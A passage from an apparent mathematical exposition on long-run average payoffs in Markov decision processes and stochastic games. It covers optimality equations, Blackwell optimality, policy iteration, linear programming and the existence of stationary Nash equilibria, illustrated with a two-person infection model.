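The number $g$, called the gain, is the best average payoff per period. The function $h$, called the bias, measures the total advantage over all time of starting in one state rather than another. In the equation, the best action maximizes today's payoff plus the expected advantage of tomorrow's state, and this maximum equals $g$ plus the advantage of today's state.

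For Ana, set $h(\text{healthy}) = 0$. The equation for the healthy state is

$$g = \max\{\, 0.02\, h(\text{ill}),\; -0.03 + 0.01\, h(\text{ill}) \,\},$$

and the equation for the ill state is $g + h(\text{ill}) = -1 + 0.8\, h(\text{ill})$. The solution is $g \approx -0.076$ and $h(\text{ill}) \approx -4.62$. Falling ill costs Ana 4.62 in total, so lowering the risk by 0.01 is worth about 0.046 a day. That is more than the 0.03 she pays, and she should take precautions.

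Only differences in $h$ matter here, because adding the same constant to every $h(s)$ leaves the equation true. *Efficient Strategy Iteration for Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) notes that such equations determine the gain uniquely but not the bias. To make the bias unique, authors define it as the total expected deviation from the average. *A Payoff-Based Policy Gradient Method* uses the same sum for games, under the name "advantage function".

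A solution of the optimality equation also proves that no other strategy does better. Whatever Ana does on a given day, her payoff plus the expected $h$ of tomorrow's state is at most $g$ plus the $h$ of today's state. If we add up these inequalities over $n$ days, every $h$ cancels except the first and the last:

$$E[\bar r_n] \;\le\; g + \frac{h(s_1) - E[h(s_{n+1})]}{n}.$$

The last term tends to zero, so no strategy earns more than $g$ in the long run, even if it uses the date, the whole history or random choices. Over one year, no strategy can beat $g$ by more than 4.62/365, or about 0.013 a day. If Ana always picks an action that attains the maximum, the inequality becomes an equality and she earns exactly $g$.

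With probability 1, the limsup of the actual average payoff over a single course of play is also at most $g$, because the actual payoffs differ from their expectations by random errors whose average tends to zero. Ana's strategy is therefore a best response under all four versions of the long-run payoff.

### When the best average depends on the starting state

With several permanent states, a single number $g$ may no longer be enough. The gain becomes a function $g(s)$ and needs an equation of its own:

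$$g(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, g(s').$$

The bias equation becomes

$$g(s) + h(s) = \max_{a \in A_g(s)} \Big[\, r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s') \Big],$$

where $A_g(s)$ contains only the actions that attain the maximum in the gain equation.

In the earlier example, an ill person became immune with probability 0.15 a day and chronically ill with probability 0.05, for a long-run average payoff of −0.25. Suppose a drug changes these probabilities to 0.19 and 0.01, which raises the average for someone newly ill to −0.05. The drug is then the better choice under the gain equation, however unpleasant it is to take, because the patient takes it for only a limited time. A comparison based on payoff and bias alone could reject the drug for its side effects. *Efficient Strategy Iteration* stresses that an algorithm must improve the bias only among actions that already optimise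 the gain.

The gain equation isn't sufficient by itself either. Suppose an ill person gets a payoff of −1 a day until she has an operation, which lowers her payoff by 5 once and makes her immune for good. Her best long-run average is 0. Waiting another day satisfies the gain equation, since tomorrow she will still be in a state whose best average is 0. But if she waits every day, her average is −1. The bias equation rules this out, because waiting would require $0 + h(\text{ill}) = -1 + h(\text{ill})$.

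Even the two equations together do not rule out some average-optimal strategies that do poorly in the short run. A patient who has the operation each day with probability 0.001 waits 999 days on average, and her long-run average payoff is still 0. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) discusses a stricter criterion, bias optimality. A stationary strategy is bias-optimal if it attains the best average and, from every state, has at least as high a bias as any other stationary strategy that attains that average. Operating at once is bias-optimal, but operating each day with probability 0.001 is not. An equilibrium for the long-run average does not require bias optimality, so a modeller who wants sensible behaviour in the short run has to impose it separately.

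### Why one simple strategy is enough

In a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, there is a deterministic stationary strategy that is optimal among all strategies from every starting state. The usual proof uses discounted payoffs and a theorem that Blackwell published in 1962. A strategy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1, or equivalently for every discount rate $\lambda$ close enough to 0. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines the proof that such a strategy exists.

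At any fixed discount rate, some deterministic stationary strategy is optimal, so only finitely many candidates need to be compared. The discounted payoffs $v$ of a candidate solve the linear equations $v = r + (1-\lambda) P v$, where $P$ is its transition matrix and $r$ lists its stage payoffs. By Cramer's rule, each entry of $v$ is a ratio of two polynomials in $\lambda$. The difference between two candidates' payoffs from the same state is also such a ratio, so it is zero either at every rate or at only finitely many.

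Ana has two candidate strategies, and their payoffs cross once, at a discount rate of about 10.2% a day. Taking precautions is better below that rate, and going without them is better above it. More candidates can produce more crossings, but only finitely many, so none occurs below some rate $\lambda_0 > 0$. A candidate that is optimal at one rate below $\lambda_0$ is therefore optimal at all of them. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) states the result in terms of discount factors, which split into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal strategy.

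The last step is to show that a Blackwell-optimal strategy is also optimal for long-run averages. For a patient player, a discounted payoff is a mixture of averages that puts nearly all its weight on long horizons. A Blackwell-optimal strategy is stationary, so its average converges to some $g(s)$, and its discounted payoff (scaled so that the weights add up to 1) converges to the same number. If another strategy had a liminf of expected averages above $g(s)$, its discounted payoff would also be higher at low discount rates, which contradicts Blackwell optimality. The limsup can't exceed $g(s)$ either, because the gain and bias of the Blackwell-optimal strategy solve the optimality equations, which bound the limsup of every strategy.

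The proof needs finiteness. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) gives a counterexample among robust decision processes, in which the transition probabilities are the worst ones in an uncertainty set. In the counterexample, two actions have the same long-run average payoff, but their discounted payoffs cross infinitely often as the discount factor approaches 1, so no strategy is Blackwell optimal.

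For a finite game, the theorem makes it much easier to check whether stationary strategies form an equilibrium, because each player's strategy only has to be compared with that player's finitely many deterministic stationary strategies. A definition of equilibrium that allows only stationary deviations, like the one in the work on policy gradients, is therefore equivalent to one that allows all deviations, as long as the equilibrium strategies are stationary.

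Blackwell's theorem does not extend from best responses to equilibria. Singh and Hemachandra (2018), in *Blackwell-Nash Equilibrium for Discrete and Continuous Time Stochastic Games*, give an example with two states in which only player 2 influences the state. In state 1, player 2 can stay or move to state 2, from which play returns to state 1 a period later. If player 1 uses the first of two actions in state 1 with probability $p$, player 2 earns $4+5p$ on average by always staying and $6-p$ by always moving. Player 2 is therefore indifferent when $p = 1/3$, and the only stationary equilibrium for the long-run average has this $p$. With a discount factor $\beta$, the equilibrium requires

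$$p = \frac{1+3\beta}{7+5\beta}.$$

This differs for every $\beta$ and tends to 1/3 as $\beta$ tends to 1. Each player has a Blackwell-optimal reply to any stationary strategy of the other, but no pair of stationary strategies is an equilibrium for all discount factors near 1.

### Computing a best response

Policy iteration, which Howard introduced in 1960, alternates between evaluating a strategy and improving it:

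1. Start with any deterministic stationary strategy.
2. Solve the linear equations for its gain and bias.
3. In each state, look for an action that leads to a higher expected gain. If there is none, look among the actions that tie on gain for one with a higher payoff plus expected bias. Keep the old action unless another is strictly better.
4. Repeat from step 2 until nothing changes.

Suppose Ana starts without precautions. Her gain is −0.091 and $h(\text{ill})$ is −4.55. Taking precautions in the healthy state scores $-0.03 - 0.01 \times 4.55 \approx -0.075$, which is better than −0.091, so she switches. Her gain is now −0.076 and $h(\text{ill}) \approx -4.62$. Going without precautions now scores −0.092, which is worse than −0.076, so the algorithm stops.

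Every change of strategy either raises the gain in at least one state or leaves the gain unchanged and raises the bias, so no strategy can come up twice and the algorithm must end. However, *Exponential Lower Bounds For Policy Iteration* (2010) constructs problems in which the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of states. Those problems involve chance, but Zhong and Ye (2026) prove in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* that exponential growth is possible without chance, even with at most four actions per state. In their discounted examples, the successive strategies correspond to counting upwards in binary.

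This happens because Howard's method changes the actions in all states at once, choosing each as if the others would stay the same. Zhong and Ye show that, when transitions are deterministic, changing only the one action with the largest improvement before evaluating the strategy again avoids the problem. This takes at most on the order of $N^3M^2\log^2(2N)$ rounds, where $N$ is the number of states and $M$ the number of state-action pairs.

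Linear programming offers another way to find a best response. Instead of strategies, the player chooses the long-run share of periods $x(s,a)$ spent in state $s$ while taking action $a$. For a unichain problem, Lozovanu and Pickl, in *On the Existence of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Average Stochastic Games*, give the program

$$\max \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, x(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a x(s',a) = \sum_{s,a} p(s' \mid s,a)\, x(s,a) \;\text{ for all } s',$$

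$$\sum_{s,a} x(s,a) = 1, \qquad x(s,a) \ge 0.$$

The first constraint requires the process to enter each state as often as it leaves it. Dividing $x(s,a)$ by the total share of state $s$ gives the probability of action $a$ in that state. States with a total share of zero are transient, and the program does not determine which actions to take in them.

The unknowns in Ana's program are the shares of healthy days without precautions ($x_1$), healthy days with them ($x_2$) and days of illness ($x_3$). The constraints reduce to $0.02x_1 + 0.01x_2 = 0.2x_3$ and $x_1+x_2+x_3 = 1$. The possible shares form a line segment from (10/11, 0, 1/11), where Ana never takes precautions, to (0, 20/21, 1/21), where she always does. Her average payoff, $-0.03x_2 - x_3$, is linear in the shares, so one end of the segment must be optimal. Always taking precautions is optimal, with an average payoff of −0.076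 compared with −0.091 for never taking them.

A player's average payoff isn't linear in the probabilities of that player's strategy. If Ana takes precautions on a random half of her healthy days, she earns −0.0837, slightly less than −0.0835, the midpoint between her payoffs from always and never taking them on those days. But Lozovanu and Pickl prove that a player's average payoff is quasi-monotonic in that player's own stationary strategy, which means that it never switches between rising and falling along a straight line from one strategy to another.

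When the best average depends on the starting state, this program can give the wrong answer. In the example with immunity and chronic illness, it would put the whole share on "immune", even for someone who is already chronically ill. Lozovanu and Pickl's general version adds the probabilities of the starting states and a second set of variables that tracks how the process gets from them to the recurrent classes. Its dual program looks for the smallest numbers $g(s)$ that satisfy, for some $h$ and for all states and actions,

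$$g(s) \ge \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, g(s'), \qquad g(s) + h(s) \ge r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s').$$

These inequalities are exactly what the cancelling argument needs to show that no strategy earns more than $g(s)$ from state $s$.

The linear program can also be solved quickly. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the older polynomial methods for linear programming may need more arithmetic operations when the numbers in the problem have more digits. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that on 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm, which removes this dependence. After averaging over the opponents' actions, one can therefore find a best response to stationary strategies using a number of arithmetic operations bounded by a polynomial in only the number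 of states and the number of the player's actions.

Grand-Clément and Petrik instead reduce the problem to a discounted one. They prove that above some threshold for the discount factor, every optimal strategy for the discounted problem is Blackwell-optimal and therefore average-optimal. In Ana's problem this threshold is about 0.898. They also give a general upper bound on the threshold, which a modeller can calculate if the payoffs and probabilities are rational numbers. Solving a single discounted problem with a discount factor above this bound then gives a best response for the long-run average, whether or not the problem is unichain.

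### A treatment with no best intensity

With infinitely many actions, a best response may not exist. Suppose a patient chooses the intensity $a$ of a treatment, any number from 0 to 1. Each day the treatment cures her for good with probability $a/2$ and does permanent harm with probability $a^2/2$. She earns 1 a day forever after a cure, 0 a day forever after harm, and 0 a day before either happens.

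If she uses a constant intensity $a > 0$, either cure or harm eventually happens, and her long-run average payoff is the probability that it is a cure:

$$\frac{a/2}{a/2 + a^2/2} = \frac{1}{1+a}.$$

| Intensity | Long-run average payoff | Expected days until cure or harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 198 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 1,998 |
| 0 | 0 | never |

Among positive constant intensities, a lower intensity always gives a higher payoff, but no treatment at all gives the lowest. The supremum is 1, and no constant intensity reaches it. Varying the intensity over time doesn't reach it either, because a payoff of 1 would require a certain cure with no risk of harm. Any day with a positive intensity carries some risk of harm, and zero intensity every day gives no cure. For any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, however, the constant intensity $a = \varepsilon$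 earns more than $1-\varepsilon$, so it is an ε-best response.

The transition probabilities change smoothly with $a$, but the recurrent classes change abruptly at $a = 0$. When $a > 0$, "ill" is transient and the only recurrent classes are "cured" and "harmed". When $a = 0$, "ill" is also recurrent, and the share of time spent ill jumps from 0 to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that the average payoff is not, in general, a continuous function of the strategy.

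The jump depends on the illness never clearing up by itself. If the patient had even a small fixed chance of a spontaneous cure each day, "ill" would be transient at every intensity, so $a = 0$ would earn 1 and be a best response.

Discounting removes the jump as well. At a discount rate of $\lambda$, the best constant intensity is $\sqrt{2\lambda/(1-\lambda)}$, as long as this is at most 1. It is 0.32 at a rate of 5% a day, 0.045 at 0.1% and 0.0045 at 0.001%. A best response exists at each of these rates, but it keeps changing as the rate falls, so none is Blackwell-optimal. The best responses converge to $a = 0$, so a modeller who took their limit would recommend no treatment, which has the lowest long-run average of all.

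With finitely many intensities, a best response exists by the finite-case theorem. If the clinic offers only multiples of 0.01, the best choice is 0.01, with an average payoff of 0.990. But this answer depends on how finely the modeller divides the scale. If the best action in a numerical solution is the smallest positive one on every grid, the underlying problem may have no best response.

### Opponents who remember

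The averaging over the others' actions assumed that they depend only on the current state. If Ben also reacts to what happened in the last $K$ days, Ana can treat those days as part of the state. Zhu and Lin show that she then faces an ordinary decision process and has a deterministic best response that depends only on the current state and the last $K$ days. Their proof is for discounted payoffs, but the enlarged problem is finite, so the finite-case theorem gives the same result for averages.

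This explains the earlier example in which Ben does the shopping if Ana's choices on the two previous days differed. Her best response is to alternate, which is not stationary in the original game but becomes stationary once the state includes her last two choices. The drawback of this method is that the enlarged problem grows quickly with the length of Ben's memory. With four states and two actions per player, it can have 68 states if Ben remembers one day, 1,092 if he remembers two and 17,476 if he remembers three.

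How much Ana must add to the state depends on how much information Ben's strategy uses, not on how far back it looks. If Ben wears a mask until the first day Ana goes without one, an event from years ago can still determine what he does today. But Ana only needs to add one yes-or-no entry to the state, recording whether she has ever gone without a mask.

Against other strategies of Ben's, Ana faces infinitely many states and may have only ε-best responses. Suppose Ben never shops until Ana first asks him to. If she first asks on day $n$, he shops from then on, except on every $n$th day. Ana earns 1 on each day that he shops, so her long-run average is $1 - 1/n$, or 0 if she never asks. Asking on day 100 is a best response to within 0.01, but no strategy is an exact best response, because she could always earn more by first asking on a later day. The game itself can have just one state and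 two actions for each player. Ana still faces infinitely many states because Ben's rule depends on how many days she has waited. She always has an ε-best response because payoffs are bounded, so some strategy comes within ε of the supremum.

A best response is also harder to find when Ben picks one of several simple strategies at random before play begins and then sticks to it. By Kuhn's theorem, such a mixture is equivalent to a single behavioural strategy. But that strategy may need the whole history, even if each strategy in the mixture remembers only a few days, because everything Ben has done so far is evidence about which one he picked. Zhu and Lin prove that a best response to such a mixture need not have bounded memory, and that computing one is hard.

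These difficulties also arise in equilibria that rely on punishment. If the players run statistical tests on one another's behaviour, a player considering a deviation has to keep track of the running results, which can take infinitely many values. Equilibrium theorems that use such tests therefore usually establish only ε-equilibria.

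## Proving that an equilibrium exists when no state is a trap

A game is irreducible when the process can always get from any state to any other. Every finite irreducible game, with any number of players, has an exact Nash equilibrium in stationary strategies, and the same strategy profile is an equilibrium from every starting state. Players therefore need no punishments or statistical tests to sustain it. Rogers (1969), in *Nonzero-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved this for two players, explained how to extend the proof to more, and adapted it to unichain games. Sobel (1971), in *Noncooperative Stochastic Games*, independently reached nearly the same results.

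### The proof for irreducible games

Rogers adapts Nash's argument for games played once, which uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Suppose a rule $F$ assigns to every point $x$ of a convex, closed and bounded set a nonempty convex subset $F(x)$ of that set. Suppose also that $F$ has a closed graph, meaning that if $x_n \to x$ and $y_n \to y$, with every $y_n$ in $F(x_n)$, then $y$ is in $F(x)$. Then, by the theorem, some point $x$ belongs to its own set $F(x)$.

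Here the points are stationary profiles, each a finite list of probabilities, one for each player, state and action. These profiles form a convex, closed and bounded set. Let $F(\sigma)$ contain every profile in which each player uses a stationary best response to $\sigma$. $F(\sigma)$ is never empty, because a player who faces stationary opponents always has a stationary best response. A profile $\sigma$ that belongs to $F(\sigma)$ is an equilibrium, even against deviations that depend on the history of play. It remains to show that $F$ has a closed graph and that each $F(\sigma)$ is convex.

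The closed graph follows from continuity. Under a profile $\sigma$ with transition matrix $P_\sigma$, the long-run shares of time $\pi_\sigma$ solve the linear equations $\pi = \pi P_\sigma$ and $\sum_s \pi(s) = 1$. In an irreducible game the solution is unique, so Cramer's rule expresses each share as a ratio of polynomials in the players' probabilities, with a denominator that is never zero. In the one-person infection chain, for example, someone who falls ill with probability $a$ and recovers with probability $b$ is ill for a share $a/(a+b)$ of the time. This fraction is continuous except when $a$ and $b$ are both zero, which would make both states traps. The average payoff

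$$g^i(\sigma) = \sum_s \pi_\sigma(s)\, r^i(s,\sigma)$$

is therefore continuous too. If a strategy does at least as well as some alternative against each profile in a convergent sequence, the limit of the strategies does at least as well as that alternative against the limit profile. Limits of best responses are therefore best responses.

Convexity takes more work, because a player's average payoff isn't linear in that player's probabilities. Fix the other players' strategies, and let $g$ and $h$ be the gain and bias from the optimality equation. Define the shortfall of an action as

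$$d(s,a) = g + h(s) - r(s,a) - \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s').$$

The optimality equation makes every shortfall at least zero, and the best actions in each state have a shortfall of exactly zero. If we average the shortfalls over the long-run shares of a stationary strategy $x$, the terms with $h$ cancel, which leaves

$$g - g(x) = \sum_s \pi_x(s) \sum_a x(a \mid s)\, d(s,a).$$

When Ana chose whether to take precautions against a daily risk of 0.02, going without them had a shortfall of 0.0162 on a healthy day. If she never takes them, she is healthy 10/11 of the time, so she loses an average of $0.0162 \times 10/11 \approx 0.0147$ a day. This is the difference between her average payoff with precautions, −0.0762, and without them, −0.0909.

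In an irreducible game every $\pi_x(s)$ is positive, so a strategy is a best response exactly when it uses only actions with zero shortfall. If two strategies do this, any mixture of their probabilities does too, so the best responses form a convex set. Kakutani's theorem then gives an equilibrium. Rogers instead proves convexity with a linear program, whose multipliers play the same role as $g$ and $h$.

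The optimality equation implies that deviating over $n$ periods can raise a player's average payoff by at most a constant times $1/n$. The stationary equilibrium is therefore also an ε-equilibrium in every sufficiently long finite game, and its payoff is a uniform equilibrium payoff.

### What changes when some states are transient

In a unichain game the long-run shares are still unique, so the continuity argument still works. But a strategy may now have $\pi_x(s) = 0$ in some states. Shortfalls in those states don't affect its average payoff, so the set of best responses may not be convex.

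Suppose Ana can isolate on healthy days, which costs her 1/11 a day and prevents infection completely. Otherwise she falls ill with probability 0.02. When ill she earns −1 a day and recovers with probability 0.2 if she accepts treatment, but with probability only 0.02 if she refuses it. These two strategies both earn −1/11:

- Always isolate, and refuse treatment if ill. She recovers eventually and is never ill again, so refusing treatment doesn't lower her average.
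- Never isolate, and accept treatment. She is ill 1/11 of the time.

Both strategies are best responses. But if she mixes them by isolating on a random half of her healthy days and accepting treatment on a random half of her sick days, she keeps falling ill and recovers slowly. She is then ill 1/12 of the time and earns −1/8, less than she earns from either strategy alone.

Rogers solves this by keeping only strategies whose actions have zero shortfall in every state, including states the process leaves for good. In the example, this rules out refusing treatment but lets Ana isolate as often as she likes. The remaining strategies always form a nonempty convex set. With $h$ fixed at zero in one state, $g$ and $h$ vary continuously with the profile, so the rule also has a closed graph. Kakutani's theorem therefore applies to this smaller set, and every strategy in it is still a best response.

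| What the proof needs | Irreducible | Unichain | Several recurrent classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoffs vary continuously | Always | Always | Not always |
| Best responses form a convex set | Always | Not always, but the smaller set is always convex | Not always |

When the process has several recurrent classes, a tiny change in a strategy can change which one it ends up in. Rogers reproduces a two-player example by Gillette that has no stationary equilibrium for this reason.

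Rogers also extends the unichain theorem to games in which periods have random lengths and players care about their average payoff per unit of time. Only the mean lengths matter, so a modeller can let each period last until someone falls ill or recovers instead of dividing time into days.

### Other proofs, and one that fails

Federgruen, Vrieze and Wanrooy (1975) derive the theorem from discounted games in *On the existence of discounted and average return equilibrium policies*. Every finite discounted game has a stationary equilibrium, so they choose one for each discount rate and let the rate tend to zero. Some sequence of these equilibria converges, because the set of strategy profiles is closed and bounded. In a unichain game, the discounted payoffs approach the average payoffs evenly enough that the equilibrium inequalities still hold in the limit, so the limiting profile is an equilibrium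 for the long-run average.

In the two-state game by Singh and Hemachandra, for example, the discounted equilibria converge to the equilibrium for average payoffs. The method fails for the treatment with no best intensity, because payoffs jump when the intensity reaches zero. Such a jump can't happen in a finite unichain game.

The proof by Federgruen and colleagues requires only that the long-run shares be continuous, so it also covers some games with several recurrent classes. For example, if some people are born immune and nobody's behaviour can change that, the starting state alone determines which recurrent class the process enters. A stationary equilibrium exists as long as behaviour never creates, merges or splits recurrent classes.

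Sobel's proof uses Brouwer's theorem, which requires a continuous rule that maps each profile to a single profile. Federgruen and colleagues point out that Sobel's rule may be discontinuous, but they explain how to repair it for unichain games.

Lozovanu and Pickl's *On Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games and Determining the Optimal Strategies* offers a shorter proof for unichain games. It relies on the earlier lemma that a player's average payoff is quasi-monotonic along a straight line between two of that player's strategies. The lemma is false, because in the isolation example the payoff falls from −1/11 at one end of the line to −1/8 at the midpoint, then rises back to −1/11 at the other end. They mix the long-run shares of time spent on each action, which is different from mixing the probabilities in a strategy. The lemma does hold if the two strategies differ in only one state, because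 the payoff is then a ratio of two linear functions.

The unichain theorem still holds, since Rogers's proof doesn't use the lemma. Results that do depend on the lemma need more caution. In a 2017 paper, Lozovanu and Pickl announce a proof that every two-player game with average payoffs has a stationary equilibrium, but Gillette's example contradicts this claim.

### Testing an infection model

Deterministic stationary strategies are enough to check whether a game is irreducible or unichain. *Solving irreducible stochastic mean-payoff games and entropy games by relative Krasnoselskii-Mann iteration* (2023) defines both conditions this way for two players. Each pair of these strategies gives a graph with an arrow from one state to another if that transition has positive probability. The game is irreducible if, in every graph, the arrows lead from each state to every other. It is unichain if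 every graph has exactly one group of mutually reachable states that no arrow leaves.

If either condition holds for every deterministic profile, it also holds for every randomised one. A randomised profile allows every transition that is possible under any deterministic profile it can produce, so states that were reachable remain reachable. If a randomised profile had two separate recurrent classes, the state couldn't leave either class under any of the deterministic profiles it can produce, so each of those profiles would also have at least two recurrent classes.

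Ana and Ben have 16 deterministic strategies each, which makes 256 graphs to check, and the number grows exponentially with the number of states. A quicker method starts with a set containing only a chosen target state. It repeatedly adds any state from which every combination of actions has a positive chance of leading into the set, until no more states qualify. If the set ends up containing all states, the target passes the test, and the process can reach it from any state under every profile. Otherwise, the players can avoid the target forever from the states left over. The game is irreducible exactly when every target passes. If even one target passes, the game is unichain, although some unichain games have no such target.

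In an infection model, the natural target is the state in which everyone is healthy. Suppose Ana and Ben, when ill, each recover with probability 0.2 a day, independently, and a healthy person's daily risk of infection is never above 0.3. If both are ill, they both recover the same day with probability 0.04. If only one is ill, that person recovers while the other stays healthy with probability at least $0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.14$. The all-healthy state is therefore reachable from every state, so the game is unichain.

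Infection from outside makes the game irreducible. If each healthy person has a daily risk of at least 0.01 even with precautions, both fall ill on the same day with probability at least 0.0001. Either can also fall ill alone. The process can then move from any state to any other through the all-healthy state. If some precautions block outside infection completely, the all-healthy state becomes permanent when both people use them, and the game is unichain but not irreducible.

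Without any outside infection, the game still passes the unichain test, so an equilibrium exists, but the theorem is no longer very informative. The disease eventually dies out under every profile, so the average payoff depends only on what the players do once everyone is healthy. Equilibrium therefore does not determine how people behave during the outbreak.

A very small risk of infection from outside causes a similar problem. If the risk is 1 in 100,000 per person per day, two healthy people wait on average about 50,000 days, or 137 years, for the next infection. The game is irreducible, but its long-run average describes centuries of play. A modeller can judge whether this matters by comparing the waiting time with the length of time the players care about.

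The unichain condition allows for seasons, because the process still returns to every combination of date and health when the state includes the day of the year. It also allows for lifelong immunity if everyone ends up immune. If some people may end up chronically ill instead, the game has several recurrent classes, and the theorem doesn't apply.

### Games in which other features replace irreducibility

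Federgruen and colleagues also prove that a stationary equilibrium exists if each player can always get from any state to any other, whatever stationary strategies the others use. Suppose Ana and Ben live together in either the city or the country, and either of them can make both move. If neither ever does, each place is a recurrent class, so the game isn't unichain. But Ben can't trap Ana in a bad place, so her discounted payoffs (before scaling) from different starting states differ by at most a fixed amount, however patient she is. The optimality equation therefore still holds in the limit as the discount rate tends to zero.

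In a single-controller game, only one player's actions affect the transition probabilities. Suppose Ben works outside the home, and his precautions alone determine who falls ill. Singh and Hemachandra report that such a game has a deterministic stationary equilibrium if Ana's payoff in each state is the sum of one term that depends on her action and another that depends on Ben's. Ana can't influence the state, and her best action in each state doesn't depend on what Ben does, so she chooses the action with the highest payoff there. Ben then faces a Markov decision process, in which he has a Blackwell-optimal deterministic strategy. The two strategies form an equilibrium for the long-run average and for all low discount rates, however many recurrent classes there are.

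If Ana's payoff isn't a sum of this kind, both players may have to randomise. This happens in Singh and Hemachandra's two-state game, where player 2 controls the transitions and, in equilibrium, stays in state 1 with probability 2/3. That game is unichain, so Rogers's theorem applies to it.

Two-player zero-sum games have deterministic stationary equilibria if only one player at a time has a choice. Federgruen and colleagues give a short proof. For every discount rate, such a game has an equilibrium in deterministic stationary strategies. There are only finitely many profiles of such strategies, so one must be an equilibrium at rates arbitrarily close to zero. By the argument behind Blackwell's theorem, it is then an equilibrium at every rate below some threshold, and therefore for the long-run average.

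This no longer holds when the players' interests aren't opposed. Suppose Ana and Ben take turns choosing a board game for the evening. After a short game the turn passes to the other person with probability 0.9, and after a long one with probability 0.1. Neither cares about their own choices. Ben earns 1 when Ana picks a short game and −1 when she picks a long one, while Ana earns 1 when Ben picks a long game and −1 when he picks a short one. Their average payoffs, with Ana's first, are:

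| | Ben picks long games | Ben picks short games |
|---|---|---|
| Ana picks short games | 0.9, 0.1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| Ana picks long games | 0.5, −0.5 | −0.1, −0.9 |

In every cell, one of them gains by switching. If Ben picks long games, Ana wants his turns to come round often, so she picks short ones. Ben then enjoys her turns and picks short games to get back to them sooner, which makes Ana want to delay his turns, and so on. In the only stationary equilibrium, both toss a coin on each of their turns. Each person's turns are then worth zero to the other, so neither cares how long they last.

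The example also contradicts Lozovanu and Pickl's claim, in their 2020 paper, that unichain games in which one player at a time chooses always have a deterministic stationary equilibrium. They claim too that all games in which one player at a time chooses have a stationary equilibrium, possibly randomised, even with several recurrent classes. But Gurvich and Naumova (2021), in *On Nash-solvability of n-person graphical games under Markov's and a priori realizations*, describe games of this type that have no equilibrium even in randomised stationary strategies, because the payoffs are discontinuous.

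### Many equilibria, and some bad ones

The theorem guarantees at least one stationary equilibrium, but there may be several. A repeated game has a single state and is therefore irreducible. As *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (2014) notes, its stationary equilibrium payoffs are the equilibrium payoffs of the game played once. Suppose Ana and Ben each earn 1 a day when they make the same choice about wearing a mask and 0 otherwise. In one equilibrium they both always wear one, in another they both never do, and in a third they each toss their own coin every day to decide. Each earns 1 a day in the first two equilibria and an average of 1/2 a day in the third.

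A stationary equilibrium can also be worse for every player than another profile. In the board-game example, it gives both players 0, although Ana would earn 0.9 and Ben 0.1 if she always picked short games and he always picked long ones. No stationary equilibrium gives these payoffs, because Ben would switch to short games.

Strategies that use the history can achieve it. Ana picks short games and Ben picks long ones until one of them deviates. If Ben deviates, Ana picks long games forever, and he can earn at most −0.5. If Ana deviates, Ben picks short games forever, which holds her to at most −0.1. Any gain from deviating is temporary and doesn't affect a long-run average, so neither player benefits.

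Folk theorems generalise this construction by showing that, under suitable conditions, players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than their minmax value. Payoffs are feasible if the players can obtain them together using some strategies. For example, Ana and Ben can alternate between the two cells in the top row, in blocks that slowly get longer, so that each cell takes up half the time in the long run. They then earn 0.2 and 0.3 on average. These payoffs exceed their minmax values of −0.1 and −0.5, so the same threats sustain this plan too.

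Irreducibility prevents players from escaping punishment. In the earlier example, Ana could become immune, and Ben could then no longer hold her payoff down. In an irreducible game, punishers can wait for the state in which their punishment works best, and that state arrives with probability 1 whatever the deviator does. The wait doesn't affect the long-run average, so the minmax value is the same from every state. *A Stochastic Game Formulation of Energy-Efficient Power Control* (2011), which models wireless transmitters, uses Dutta's result that the feasible and equilibrium payoffs also don't depend on the starting state.

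Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, established this link with repeated games even though a changing state gives players many more ways to deviate. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, relaxed the assumption that everyone sees everyone's actions. In their model, players see only public signals that depend on the actions. For instance, people may see who falls ill but not who wore a mask at work. The theorem requires that the signals be informative enough and that no single player can stop the process from being irreducible.

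These results concern players who discount the future little in the time it takes the state to change. Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, instead shorten the periods while keeping the discount rate and the rate of state changes fixed per unit of time. This model suits a chronic illness better, because people make many decisions before their health changes. Threats still support many equilibria, but the current state still matters because players discount future payoffs substantially before the state changes.

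History-dependent strategies allow so many equilibria that a modeller needs some way to choose among them. Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, select one whose payoffs match an egalitarian point and approximate it to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. A modeller can instead allow only stationary equilibria, which usually leaves far fewer candidates but excludes cooperation that depends on threats.

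## Computing and checking an equilibrium: two people who can infect each other

Ana and Ben's infection game is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose time runs continuously, with the average length of an illness as the unit. An event with rate $\rho$ has a chance of about $\rho\,dt$ in a very short interval $dt$. The rules are:

- A healthy person falls ill at rate 0.1 from outside the house, plus 1.9 while the partner is ill.
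- An ill person recovers at rate 1 and can then catch the disease again.
- Being ill costs 1 per unit of time.
- A healthy person can use protection, which blocks every infection and costs 0.15 per unit of time while in use. An ill person has no choice to make.

If an illness lasts five days on average, an unprotected person falls ill after about 50 days with a healthy partner and after about 2.5 days with an ill one. Both players always see who is ill, and each wants to minimize their own long-run average cost.

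### The four-state chain

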